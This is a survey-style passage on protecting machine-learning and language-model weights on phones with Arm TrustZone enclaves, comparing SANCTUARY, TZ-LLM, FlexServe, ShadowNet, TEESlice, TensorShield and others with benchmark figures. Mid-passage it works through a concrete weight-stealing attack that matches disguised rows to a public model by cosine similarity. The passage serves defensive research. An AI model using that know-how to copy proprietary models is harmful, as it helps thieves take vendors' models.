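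A third-party developer can therefore use the platform's model, accept that a determined user may copy theirs, or keep the valuable model on a server. Android's software supports combinations of these options. With Google's hybrid system, an app can use Gemini Nano where it is available and a cloud model elsewhere. A developer could also put a less valuable model on the phone and send difficult requests to a better one on their own server, although the app would then lose some of the privacy and offline use that on-device models provide. Protected virtual machines could also let developers run private code without entering the secure world.

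### How SANCTUARY would admit developers

SANCTUARY, the design Offline Model Guard builds on, would let any developer use an enclave without putting the phone at risk, because third-party programs would stay in the normal world. A developer could include an enclave program in an ordinary app and distribute it through an app store.

SANCTUARY relies on a feature of Arm's TZC-400, a newer memory controller. Older controllers check only whether a memory request is secure or non-secure. The TZC-400 can also check an identification number that shows which part of the chip sent the request. SANCTUARY gives each processor core its own number and reserves a region of memory for one core.

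Brasser and colleagues give an example with eight cores, numbered 0 to 7, and an enclave on core 7. Each memory region has a 32-bit setting. The lower 16 bits determine which cores may read the region, and the upper 16 bits determine which may write to it. Giving core 7 sole read and write access means turning on only bits 7 and 23, which makes the setting 0x800080 in hexadecimal.

| Memory region | Cores with non-secure access | Setting |
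|---|---|---|
| Enclave's memory | Core 7 only | 0x800080 |
| Android's memory | Cores 0 to 6 | 0x7F007F |
| Memory shared by Android and the enclave | Cores 0 to 7 | 0xFF00FF |
| Secure world's memory | None | 0x0 |

Android's cores cannot read the enclave's memory, which protects the model. Core 7 cannot read Android's memory either, so a malicious developer's enclave program can reach only its own memory and the area it shares with its own app. This answers the phone makers' objection. Secure-world software can still read everything, so the model's owner has to trust the phone maker.

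To start an enclave, Android chooses the least busy core, stops using it, and loads the enclave's files into memory. The secure world locks that memory and checks the phone maker's signature on a small supporting library. The core then restarts from trusted firmware and runs the library, which starts the developer's program at EL0.

Brasser and colleagues built a prototype on a HiKey 960 development board. Starting an enclave took about 200 milliseconds and closing it took about 100. Start-up took around 450 milliseconds when they blocked the enclave from using the second-level cache, which the cores share. They did this because an attacker on another core can sometimes infer secrets from changes in a shared cache. Either start-up time would be acceptable for a model that stays loaded between uses.

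However, the prototype did not fully demonstrate the isolation. The HiKey 960 gives all its cores the same identification number, so its memory controller cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore tested separate numbers in Arm's simulation software and measured the speed on the real board. They argue that the timings are realistic because the chip already attaches a number to every request. This is reasonable for speed, but they did not test the complete design on a physical chip.

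SANCTUARY would also constrain the model. Each enclave has one core and no accelerator. Programs that process a lot of data could slow down considerably without the shared cache. One stage of the enclave's start-up took 145 milliseconds without it, instead of 4. Offline Model Guard's speech model avoided most of this problem because its 49 kilobytes of weights fit in the 64-kilobyte private data cache of each of the board's faster cores. Bayerl and colleagues also assumed hardware that divides the shared cache between programs, which would let an enclave use it safely.

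### What the phone maker would have to do

SANCTUARY would still need the phone maker's cooperation, but only once per type of phone instead of once per developer. The phone needs a TZC-400 or an equivalent, and Brasser and colleagues found little public information about which phones had one. The phone's chip must also give different numbers to at least some of its cores. The researchers say this requires no change to the cores, but a phone maker probably could not add it to existing phones with a software update.

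The phone maker would also have to change its most sensitive software. The prototype added 1,313 lines of code to the secure world and the firmware, more than half of them in two new trusted applications, one for attestation and one for sealing data. The phone maker would also have to sign the supporting library. Brasser and colleagues argue that the trusted computing base would still shrink, because outside developers' programs would leave the secure world. The reduction would be small on phones that have never allowed such programs there.

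*LEAP* (2021) has similar aims but focuses more on apps that use machine learning. Its enclaves can use the GPU, and it includes tools to help developers prepare their code. The phone maker would have to install a firmware patch and an additional module in the secure world. *Pearl-TEE* (Huang, Rudchenko and colleagues, 2018) proposed another way to support untrusted applications in TrustZone, with a measured slowdown of less than 20%.

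With designs like these, a phone maker could approve one isolation system and then let developers use it freely. But the phone maker would do the work and take the risk, while most of the benefit would go to other companies. None of these papers offers a commercial reason for the phone maker to agree.

### Attempts to reproduce published defences

In their 2024 survey, Nayan and colleagues checked how often developers could get the working code they would need to try a published defence. They looked for the code in each paper and online, and contacted the researchers if the paper was recent. Two graduate students in cybersecurity then had up to a week to reproduce each paper's results.

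The survey's table lists 25 defences of all kinds. Code was available for 18, and the students reproduced 16. They reproduced all seven methods that encrypt, disguise or convert the model file, but only three of the seven enclave-based designs: SANCTUARY, DarkneTZ and ShadowNet. Two others, MyTEE and Slalom, had public code, but the students could not reproduce the published results with it. Offline Model Guard and Graviton, a design for GPUs, had no public code. Across the survey, the usual causes of failure were missing components, dead download links and incompatible software or hardware.

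A "yes" in this table is fairly weak evidence that a defence would work on a phone. The survey describes only one of the three successful enclave tests in detail, that of ShadowNet, which splits a model between the two worlds. The students reproduced its results with MobileNet, AlexNet and MiniVGG, three models from the original paper, but could not test any of the models that the survey collected from real apps. ShadowNet can run with an emulated enclave, and the researchers say elsewhere in the survey that they did not have the device it requires. The test therefore probably showed that the software gave the right results, but did not test the hardware isolation.

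*LEAP* reports that SANCTUARY's code was not public, while Nayan and colleagues list it as both public and reproduced. The code may have become available between the two papers. But a successful run on an unmodified HiKey 960 could not confirm the memory isolation, because the board cannot distinguish between its cores.

Using ShadowNet also took far more work than the students expected. They had to prepare the model with a particular programming interface, choose how to disguise the weights, split the model according to a set of rules and generate separate weights for the enclave. They then had to write an ordinary app and a trusted application to run the two parts. ShadowNet's enclave mode supports only TensorFlow Lite, so models in other formats would need conversion, which can make them less accurate. A developer would still have to find a phone maker willing to admit the trusted application.

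## Running a whole language model in the secure world

Even a phone maker with full control of the secure world would find it hard to run a language model there. Offline Model Guard's speech recogniser had 49 kilobytes of weights, while a language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The language model also needs the phone's neural processing unit (NPU) to answer quickly, but phones normally assign the NPU to Android.

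### How little memory the secure world has

Phone makers usually set aside a fixed amount of secure memory when the phone starts, enough for the small jobs that most trusted applications do. In the example setup in OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secure world gets 32 megabytes. The secure operating system uses one megabyte and memory shared with the normal world uses another, leaving 30 for all trusted applications combined. Huawei's *Secure Memory Configuration*, written for its Kunpeng server processors, gives 128 megabytes as an example for end-user devices.

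VanNostrand and colleagues had already encountered this limit with image models. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, calculated that MobileNet needed 133.1 megabytes of memory, while OP-TEE provided 16. They changed OP-TEE's settings on a Raspberry Pi so that the secure memory could hold the weights, intermediate results and secure operating system. An administrator can set aside up to 512 gigabytes of secure memory on Huawei's servers.

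The small memory limit is therefore a configuration choice rather than a TrustZone requirement. But Android cannot use memory that the secure world reserves at startup, even when nobody is using the model. A server can spare that memory more easily than a phone.

The secure world's software also lacks features that inference engines commonly need. OP-TEE does not support C++ libraries or let a trusted application run several threads at once.

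### Phone memory in 2026

According to *TZ-LLM*, ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory, and many have much less. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes and found 8.83 gigabytes in use just after startup. That left about 7.2 gigabytes, while the 8-billion-weight model in TZ-LLM's main example needs 8.4 gigabytes. Android could free some memory by discarding data it keeps to make apps open faster, but those apps would then open more slowly.

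Phones are not gaining memory to make up for this. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on models for phones reports that memory is expensive and that phones are getting less of it. Google's Pixel 11 Pro, for example, has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. The engineer also warns that an app on a phone with 8 gigabytes can reliably use only about 2, and that the system is likely to shut it down if it uses more. A trusted application would not face the same automatic shutdown, but the memory it used would be unavailable to ordinary apps.

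### Why the memory must be contiguous

A TrustZone memory controller can protect only a few regions, and each must be one contiguous range of physical addresses. On a phone that has been running for a while, free pages are scattered among pages that apps are using.

Android's Linux kernel has a Contiguous Memory Allocator (CMA), which reserves a range of addresses at startup but lets ordinary programs use the range in the meantime, as long as the kernel can move their pages. When the secure world needs the memory, the kernel copies each occupied page elsewhere, updates the page table of the program that owns it, and hands over the emptied page.

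This copying is slow. Wu and colleagues measured it on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory, about half of it in use. Obtaining 8 gigabytes of contiguous memory took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.57 seconds for the same amount in scattered pages.

### The cost of a cold start

TZ-LLM, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, protects the entire model, unlike designs that run only part of a model in the enclave. It takes memory from Android when a request arrives and returns it later. To show what needed improving, the researchers first timed a simple version that prepared everything from scratch for each request.

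They used Meta's Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights and a prompt of 512 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The preparation took 11.6 seconds:

| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Start the inference engine | 0.06 |
| Read the description of the model | 0.45 |
| Prepare the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens | 1.80 |
| Allocate memory for intermediate results | 0.17 |
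| Allocate memory for the weights | 4.18 |
| Load the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 |
| Total | 11.60 |

Initialisation therefore took 2.3 seconds, allocation 4.35, loading 4.05 and decryption 0.9. An unprotected app would also have to initialise the engine and load the weights if they were not already in memory. Only decryption and the extra time it takes to get contiguous memory are specific to the enclave.

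Processing the prompt on the main processor then took another 164.6 seconds, so the user would wait almost three minutes for the first token of the answer:

11.6 s + 164.6 s = 176.2 s

The researchers found that the board's NPU could process prompts for this model 12.5 times as fast. Applying that figure here gives an estimate of the wait with an NPU:

11.6 s + (164.6 s ÷ 12.5) ≈ 24.8 s

The NPU would save about 151 seconds, or 86% of the wait. Preparation would then account for nearly half of the remaining time, so it would be worth shortening too. The NPU makes generating the answer only 1.3 times as fast. A model can process many prompt tokens together, but it generates the answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the NPU idle.

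### Loading the weights while the model runs

TZ-LLM reduces the preparation time with a method called pipelined restoration. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the enclave knows which weights it will need next. It can start computing with the first layer while it is still preparing later ones. Each batch of weights goes through these steps:

1. The secure operating system asks Android for memory immediately after the block the model already has, and checks that the new memory really is adjacent.
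2. Android's file system reads the encrypted weights directly into the new memory, which the normal world can still access.
3. The secure operating system extends the protected region to cover the new memory, which locks Android out.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and uses them.

Loading the encrypted weights directly into their final place avoids an extra copy.

Different parts of the hardware can work on different layers at once. For example, while the NPU multiplies matrices for layer 1, the main processor can decrypt the weights for layer 2 and the storage can deliver those for layer 3.

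The main processor has the most competing work, because it allocates memory, decrypts weights and does some of the model's calculations. TZ-LLM runs the model's calculations first whenever any are ready, and otherwise prepares the weights that the model will need soonest. It also divides allocation and decryption into short tasks, so that an urgent calculation does not wait for a long task to finish. In tests with little free memory and 20% of the weights already loaded, the wait for the first token was at most 9.9% longer than the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

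After answering a request, TZ-LLM can keep the weights of the early layers in secure memory so that the next request starts immediately. If Android needs the space, TZ-LLM releases weights from the last layer backwards, which keeps the remaining block contiguous. It erases the memory before returning it. The model's intermediate results have a separate protected region because they take up more space as the answer gets longer and aren't needed once it is finished.

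To shorten the 2.3 seconds of initialisation, which pipelining does not reduce, TZ-LLM saves an encrypted copy of the initialised engine and restores it for each request. The secure world also does not provide threads, so TZ-LLM pairs each thread in the enclave with one in an ordinary app, which Android schedules as usual.

This approach is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of their weights for each token. TZ-LLM loads all the groups because it cannot predict which ones will be needed. A model like Apple's larger on-device one, which uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, would lose much of the benefit of its design.

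### Sharing the NPU

Android apps use the NPU for jobs such as recognising text and improving photographs, so it cannot be reserved for the secure world. Giving each world a complete driver would add a lot of code to the secure world and make switching slow. On the researchers' board, the NPU driver and the parts of Linux it depends on have more than 60,000 lines of code, whereas the original secure operating system has 17,000. Each switch between two complete drivers would take about 32 milliseconds, because the driver taking over would have to set up the device again.

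TZ-LLM leaves most of the driver in Android, where it manages the NPU's power, speed and queue of jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world handles only the model's jobs:

1. The secure driver prepares a job in secure memory and puts an empty placeholder in Android's queue.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front, Android's driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks Android from the NPU's controls and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
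4. It waits for any job that Android has already started to finish.
5. It gives the NPU access to secure memory and starts the model's job.
6. When the job finishes, it removes the access and returns the NPU to Android.

The NPU must finish any Android job before it gains access to secure memory, because otherwise that job could copy the weights to ordinary memory. A compromised Android could also try to repeat the model's jobs or run them out of order, so the secure driver numbers each job and rejects any that is out of sequence.

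The secure driver runs without special privileges, which limits the damage a bug in it could do. The design adds only 112 lines to the secure operating system. However, the trusted application also contains the entire llama.cpp inference engine and OpenSSL, a large cryptography library. An attacker who exploited a flaw in either could still obtain the model.

### How much slower protection makes the model

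In tests, TZ-LLM ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, 16 gigabytes of memory and an NPU that can perform up to 6 trillion operations per second. The board used OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system. The four models, all with 8-bit weights, were, from smallest to largest, TinyLlama-1.1B (1.0 gigabyte), Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B (7.9 gigabytes). Another program filled between 6 and 13 gigabytes of memory, so the kernel had to move many pages.

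The test prompts came from three collections: general chat, chat summaries and instructions for operating a phone's apps. The researchers measured the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. They compared TZ-LLM with a simple enclave and two unprotected versions:

| Compared with | TZ-LLM's time to first token |
|---|---|
| Simple enclave that starts cold and has no NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter |
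| Unprotected model that loads its weights from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer |
| Unprotected model with its weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer for summaries and phone instructions; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for general chat |

Once the answer had begun, TZ-LLM produced tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly than an unprotected model. The user would hardly notice this.

The delay before the answer is a bigger problem, and the 5.2–28.3% range can understate it. With prompts of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, TZ-LLM took 22.2–55.3% longer to start answering than the unprotected version that loaded from storage. The difference was at most 22.3% with 32 tokens and 15.2% with 512. With a short prompt, both versions spend most of their time waiting for storage. A long prompt keeps the NPU busy long enough for the extra work to be done in the meantime. With a medium-length prompt, the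 main processor slows the whole process because it has to allocate memory and decrypt weights on top of its share of the model's calculations.

A phone maker might keep its assistant loaded all day, so the comparison with a model already in memory also matters. General chat had the shortest prompts, so loading the weights accounted for most of the delay. Keeping more weights in secure memory would reduce this delay but leave less memory for other apps.

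TZ-LLM had a modest effect on other programs. When an object detector or an image classifier ran on the NPU alongside the language model, sharing the NPU between worlds slowed those programs by up to 3.8% more than sharing it within the normal world. Scores on Geekbench, a test of everyday computing tasks, fell by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM repeatedly allocated memory and processed prompts.

### The disagreement over page-level protection

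A hypervisor could avoid the need for contiguous memory by using stage-2 page tables to hide individual pages from Android, wherever they are in memory. TZ-LLM rejects this because it would slow ordinary apps for as long as the protection was on. The processor would have to consult two sets of page tables whenever it looked up an address it had not used recently. On the test board, this reduced Geekbench scores by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. Moving pages to make contiguous memory slows apps only at the start of a request.

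They also argued that pipelining could hide the time spent moving pages, because the kernel could free 3.8 gigabytes a second with four threads, while the board's storage could deliver only about 2. Stage-2 tables would not stop devices from reading memory directly, so highly privileged software would also have to monitor the IOMMU's settings.

FlexServe, a later system from the same institute, uses page-level protection anyway. It runs the language model in the secure world but keeps the weights in normal-world pages that a small hypervisor has removed from Android's stage-2 tables. The hypervisor also removes these pages from the SMMU's tables and intercepts Android's attempts to change the SMMU's settings. The hypervisor and a supporting part in the secure monitor total about 4,500 lines of code, all of which the model's owner has to trust.

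Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46% in ordinary programs, similar to the earlier result. To avoid this, they turn off the stage-2 tables when nobody has used the model for a while. The secure monitor first records a hash of the hypervisor's code and data. Before turning the protection back on, it checks the hash to make sure Android hasn't tampered with the code or data, which takes about 3 milliseconds. But as *TZ-LLM* points out, turning off this kind of protection requires erasing the weights first. A phone therefore can't avoid the slowdown while keeping the model ready.

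FlexServe also manages memory more flexibly. In one test, keeping 8 gigabytes permanently in the secure world reduced a database's speed from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. Releasing the memory after every request avoided this but made the wait for the model's first token much longer. In FlexServe, Android determines how much memory to reclaim, and the enclave selects which pages to release. The enclave releases weights first because it can reload them, whereas it would have to encrypt and save the record of a conversation. With FlexServe, ordinary programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

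FlexServe uses Android's existing NPU driver instead of a new, smaller one. While the model is using the NPU, the hypervisor isolates the driver from the rest of Android. Switching between isolated and normal use takes 0.21 milliseconds.

Starting with no weights in memory, FlexServe produced its first token 1.43 to 2.42 times as fast as a version that used pipelining, the NPU and contiguous memory. That version resembles TZ-LLM, but the researchers did not test TZ-LLM itself. When no other program was taking up memory, FlexServe and the comparison version performed about equally well. Page-level protection is therefore most useful when other programs are using much of the phone's memory, which is probably the usual case.

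FlexServe assumes that Android's kernel is trustworthy when the phone starts and that an attacker takes it over only later. This assumption is less safe when the person likely to steal the model owns the phone, because some phones let their owners install a modified kernel. The phone maker would have to prevent the protected model from running on a phone that had started with a modified kernel.

### Doing without the NPU

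Other researchers have tried to make the main processor fast enough. According to Wu and colleagues, SmartZone, a 2025 follow-up to the work of Xie and colleagues, can run language models in the secure world using several threads but no accelerator.

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of calculation instead. It runs complete vision transformers, which process images but have a similar structure to many language models, under OP-TEE on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier board. Much of a transformer's work is multiplying an input by a table of *n* × *m* weights. TEE-X replaces this table with two smaller ones, of *n* × *h* and *h* × *m* weights, which reduces the multiplications for each row of input from *nm* to *h*(*n* + *m*). If *n* and *m* are both 1,000 and *h* is 100, the number falls from 1,000,000 to 200,000.

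A smaller *h* makes the model faster but usually less accurate. The researchers added random noise to one layer at a time, measured how many more mistakes the model made, and gave a larger *h* to the layers where noise caused the most mistakes. They then trained the smaller tables to imitate the original model. They also used processor instructions that handle four numbers at once.

TEE-X matched the GPU's speed in some configurations when processing a single image. The GPU has a bigger advantage with several images because it can process them together. The method avoids putting an accelerator driver in the secure world, but the vendor has to retrain the model. Wilson and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model with billions of weights.

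### From a development board to a phone

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both ran on development boards, whose owners can replace the firmware and the secure operating system. On a phone, the usual restrictions on the secure world would apply to them, and in FlexServe's design the device vendor signs the trusted application that runs the model.

The boards also differ from phones in ways that affect the timings. The Orange Pi read its weights from a 1-terabyte solid-state drive of the kind used in laptops, and different storage could change which step is the bottleneck. A newer phone's NPU could also be faster than the board's. That would shorten the total wait but leave TZ-LLM less computing time to overlap with loading and decryption, so protection might account for a larger share of the delay.

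It is also uncertain whether every NPU's software would work in an enclave. TZ-LLM examined an open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that it could be split in the same way, but built its system only for Rockchip's. Wu and colleagues could not adapt the chip maker's NPU software because its code is closed, so they relied on a community project that had reverse-engineered how to control the NPU.

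Both teams created most of their memory pressure with a program designed to fill memory. TZ-LLM also ran that program and the language model on different processor cores, so they did not compete for processor time. Real apps need memory at unpredictable times, and Android may close some of them to make room for a large model. The tests measured speed but not battery use or heat, which could be a problem during long conversations.

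Standard software has begun to support borrowed secure memory. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tee-prot-dma-buf-for-v6.18'* describes a change that lets OP-TEE borrow contiguous memory while a device is running, so the device does not have to reserve it all at startup. Linux cannot access the memory until OP-TEE returns it. The developers listed secure video playback, secure video recording and trusted on-screen interfaces as the initial uses, but not machine learning models.

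## Splitting a model between the secure and normal worlds

TZ-LLM and FlexServe keep the whole model in the enclave and temporarily give the enclave access to the neural processor. Other researchers have left the accelerator under Android's control and sent it only part of the model. The enclave keeps the parts an attacker would need to copy the model, and the accelerator does most of the arithmetic. This could let a small, slow enclave protect a large model, but attacks have produced good copies of the models many of these schemes were meant to protect.

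The usual split separates a model's linear layers from its non-linear ones. A linear layer takes an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W* to give the output *Wx*. Between the linear layers are non-linear ones such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the non-linear layers account for only about 1.5% of the arithmetic. The linear layers do nearly all the rest, so they benefit most from an accelerator, but they also contain the weights that an attacker would want to steal.

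### Selected layers

DarkneTZ (2020) keeps a model's last layers in the enclave and runs the earlier ones in the normal world. The last layers turn general features of an image, such as edges and shapes, into a decision, so they seem the most private part. Among other early schemes, Serdab (2020) protects the first layers, SOTER (2022) protects layers chosen at random, and a scheme known as Magnitude (2022) protects the weights with the largest values.

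In each case, a thief gets a model with pieces missing, which is useless on its own. But many vendors build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the weights only slightly. A thief who recognises the public model can fill the gaps with the public model's weights and then train the result a little.

### Blinded inputs

Slalom (2018) sends the accelerator every linear layer but hides the data. The enclave adds a random list of numbers *r* to the input, and the accelerator multiplies the sum by the weights. The enclave then subtracts *Wr*, which it or the vendor has calculated in advance:

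*W*(*x* + *r*) − *Wr* = *Wx*

Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input *x* is (1, 2) and *r* is (5, 3). The accelerator receives *x* + *r*, which is (6, 5), and returns (17, 21). The enclave subtracts *Wr*, which is (13, 14), and gets *Wx*, which is (4, 7).

In practice, the numbers are integers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. Every value of *x* + *r* is then equally likely, so the value sent to the accelerator reveals nothing about *x*. The enclave must use a new *r* each time, because subtracting two messages with the same *r* would reveal the difference between their inputs.

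This method does not work for non-linear layers. If *x* is −4 and *r* is 5, ReLU(*x* + *r*) − ReLU(*r*) is 1 − 5 = −4, but ReLU(*x*) is 0. The enclave therefore has to run those layers itself, and data passes back and forth at every linear layer.

Slalom lets a user hide a photograph from an untrusted accelerator, but it doesn't protect the vendor's model, because the accelerator needs the unencrypted weights *W*.

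### Disguised weights

ShadowNet (2023) also runs the non-linear layers in the enclave and the linear ones outside, but it transforms and reorders the weights before sending them out. A simplified version shows the principle. The enclave sends the accelerator

*W*′ = *DPW*

where *P* is a permutation, which shuffles the rows of *W*, and *D* is a diagonal scaling, which multiplies each row by its own secret number. The accelerator returns *W*′*x*, and the enclave reverses the two steps:

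*Wx* = *P*ᵀ*D*⁻¹(*W*′*x*)

Take the same *W* and *x* as before. *P* swaps the two rows, and *D* multiplies the new first row by 2 and the new second row by 3:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original weights *W* | rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) |
| After the swap, *PW* | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
| After scaling, *W*′ = *DPW* | rows (2, 6) and (6, 3) |
| Accelerator's answer, *W*′*x* | (14, 12) |
| After dividing by 2 and 3 | (7, 4) |
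| After swapping back | (4, 7) |

The enclave does very little work. For a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, it performs 768 divisions and some reordering, while the accelerator does 589,824 multiplications. A thief guessing the order of the rows would face 768! possibilities, far too many to try.

### Matching the disguise to a public model

The weakness is that neither step changes a row's direction. The disguised row (6, 3) is three times as long as (2, 1) but points the same way. If the private model came from a public one, each private row still points nearly the same way as the public row it started from.

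Suppose the public model's rows are (2, 1.1) and (0.9, 3). The thief compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point exactly the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

| Disguised row | Similarity to public row (2, 1.1) | Similarity to public row (0.9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 0.734 | 0.9995 |
| (6, 3) | 0.999 | 0.685 |

The second disguised row clearly belongs first, which reveals the permutation. The thief can then estimate each secret multiplier by comparing lengths. The row (6, 3) is 2.94 times as long as its public counterpart, so dividing by 2.94 gives about (2.04, 1.02), close to the true (2, 1). The same calculation turns (2, 6) into about (0.99, 2.97), close to (1, 3). A little training can correct the remaining error. Real layers have hundreds of numbers in each row, so two unrelated rows are much less likely to look alike than in this example.

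This attack requires the thief to know which public model the vendor started with. If the vendor had trained the model from scratch, the thief would have no public weights to match against the disguised ones.

### No Privacy Left Outside

Zhang and colleagues tested how well these schemes protect against a thief who uses public models. They reviewed 15 papers, sorted ten of the schemes into five types and attacked one of each type. They excluded the other five schemes, including Slalom, three of them because they do not protect the weights.

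The researchers started with a public model of the same or equivalent structure and copied the exposed weights into it, after undoing the disguise in ShadowNet's case. They then used the protected model to label a set of images, less than 1% the size of its training data, and trained the copy on those labels. The protected model returned only a label, such as "cat", without a confidence score. This is realistic for small classifiers, since all 24 popular apps the researchers checked worked this way.

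The 12 main tests combined three image models (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) with four datasets. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and the average over all 12 tests. The average is relative to an attack on a model kept entirely inside the enclave, where the thief has only the public model and the labels.

| Scheme | What the enclave protected | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average relative accuracy |
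|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers; disguised the rest | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights and non-linear layers | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers; scaled the rest | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Whole model in enclave | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00 |

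ShadowNet, the most elaborate of the five, was on average no better than no protection, and the attack recovered 95% of its disguised weights. A membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training data, was right about 58% to 70% of the time against the five schemes and about 70% of the time with no protection. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

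Protecting more of the model helps, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict how much is enough. With AlexNet, protecting the last layers meant running 39% of the model's arithmetic in the enclave for two datasets and all of it for the other two. On average, the four schemes with an adjustable split had to run 82% to 95% of the arithmetic in the enclave to match full protection against copying, which left little for the accelerator.

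### Small private additions to a public model

Zhang and colleagues attributed the problem to vendors training the model on private data before dividing it, which lets the private training affect every layer. Their own scheme, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It keeps the public model unchanged as a "backbone" and uses the private data to train only small extra layers, called slices, which connect nearby layers of the backbone. The slices run in the enclave, while the accelerator runs the backbone's linear layers, which anyone can download.

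Making the slices small enough takes several rounds of training. The vendor starts with many slices, each about 18 times smaller than the corresponding backbone layer. Each slice has a number that controls how much it contributes to the result, and training adjusts these numbers along with the weights. The vendor repeatedly removes the slices with the lowest numbers and retrains the rest, aiming to keep the model's accuracy within 1% of the original.

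TEESlice hides the data it sends to the accelerator in the same way as Slalom. This matters for the weights too, because someone who saw enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could calculate the weights in between. The enclave also checks the accelerator's answers with a method called Freivalds' algorithm. It chooses a secret random list *s* and calculates *s*ᵀ*W* in advance. When the accelerator returns *y* as the value of *Wx*, the enclave checks that

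*s*ᵀ*y* = (*s*ᵀ*W*)*x*

For the earlier *W* and *x*, with *s* = (3, 1), *s*ᵀ*W* is (7, 6) and both sides equal 19. A wrong answer would very probably fail the check, which takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

In the same 12 tests, copies of models protected by TEESlice had an average relative accuracy of 1.23. This is slightly worse than full protection, but a further test with up to 30,000 labelled examples found no statistically significant difference between the two. The enclave did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. The protected models lost an average of 0.34% of their accuracy, excluding AlexNet, where the new backbone was better than the original model.

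The speed tests used a desktop with an Intel SGX enclave and an NVIDIA graphics card. TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for a model entirely in the enclave and 103 to 495 for an unprotected one. The slices took 40% of the processing time, moving data took 36%, the non-linear layers took 21% and the graphics card's work took only 2.84%. These proportions may differ on a phone, because its processors run at different speeds from a desktop's.

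TEESlice has the strongest security argument of the early schemes because the weights it exposes contain nothing private. However, the vendor must retrain the model and needs a suitable public model to build on. Zhang and colleagues suggested using TEESlice for language models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a relatively small set of extra weights, but they tested only BART, an older language model, on three classification tasks. A chatbot may be easier to copy through its answers than a classifier because it gives whole sentences instead of labels.

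### TensorShield

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, returned to dividing a model after training but chose what to hide more carefully. They worked with tensors, the individual tables of weights, instead of whole layers. TensorShield gives each tensor a score with two parts:

score = contribution to training × (1 − similarity of attention)

The first part measures how much the model's errors fell during training because of changes to the tensor. The second compares which areas of an image the private and public models rely on at that tensor. If they rely on the same areas, the thief can get the same ability from the public model, so hiding the tensor adds little protection. The vendor then simulates thefts, hiding more of the highest-scoring tensors until the stolen copy is at most about one percentage point more accurate than one made by attacking a fully protected model.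 To save time, TensorShield predicts the outcome of each simulated theft from the first few rounds of training.

TensorShield can place a hidden tensor in the enclave or disguise it for the accelerator, whichever is faster. Phone GPUs are much weaker than desktop ones, so for a small calculation, removing the disguise can take more time than the GPU saves. TensorShield also disguises only the intermediate results that reveal the most about the training data.

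In tests of four image models on a HiKey 960 board with 64 megabytes of secure memory, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the enclave, and 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers. An attacker's copies of the models protected by TensorShield were 1.03 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected model.

This result is much better than DarkneTZ's, and it was achieved on a mobile board, but the exposed weights may still be useful to a thief. The vendor chooses what to hide by simulating one kind of theft, and the researchers measured security against the same kind. A thief with more data or a different method might do better, since many privately trained weights are still readable. TEESlice avoids this uncertainty by never exposing such weights.

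### Masks that change the direction

Other researchers tried to repair the disguises by adding a mask, so that each row points in a new direction. The ideal mask would be a table of random numbers *R*, as large as *W*. The accelerator would receive *W* + *R* instead of *W*, and the enclave would subtract *Rx* from the answer. But calculating *Rx* takes as much work as calculating *Wx*, so using the accelerator would save the enclave no work. A practical mask needs a pattern that takes less work to remove.

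*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a low-rank mask, in which every row is a mixture of the same few secret directions. The mask changes every weight, but the enclave can remove it by calculating only a few products. The paper reported a relative copying accuracy of 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. The method took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, while running everything in the enclave took 112 times as long.

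ArrowCloak, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Game of Arrows*, uses a single secret direction. The same paper introduced ArrowMatch, an attack that matches rows to a public model as described above and defeated five earlier schemes. ArrowCloak was the remedy. It replaces each row *w*ᵢ with

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

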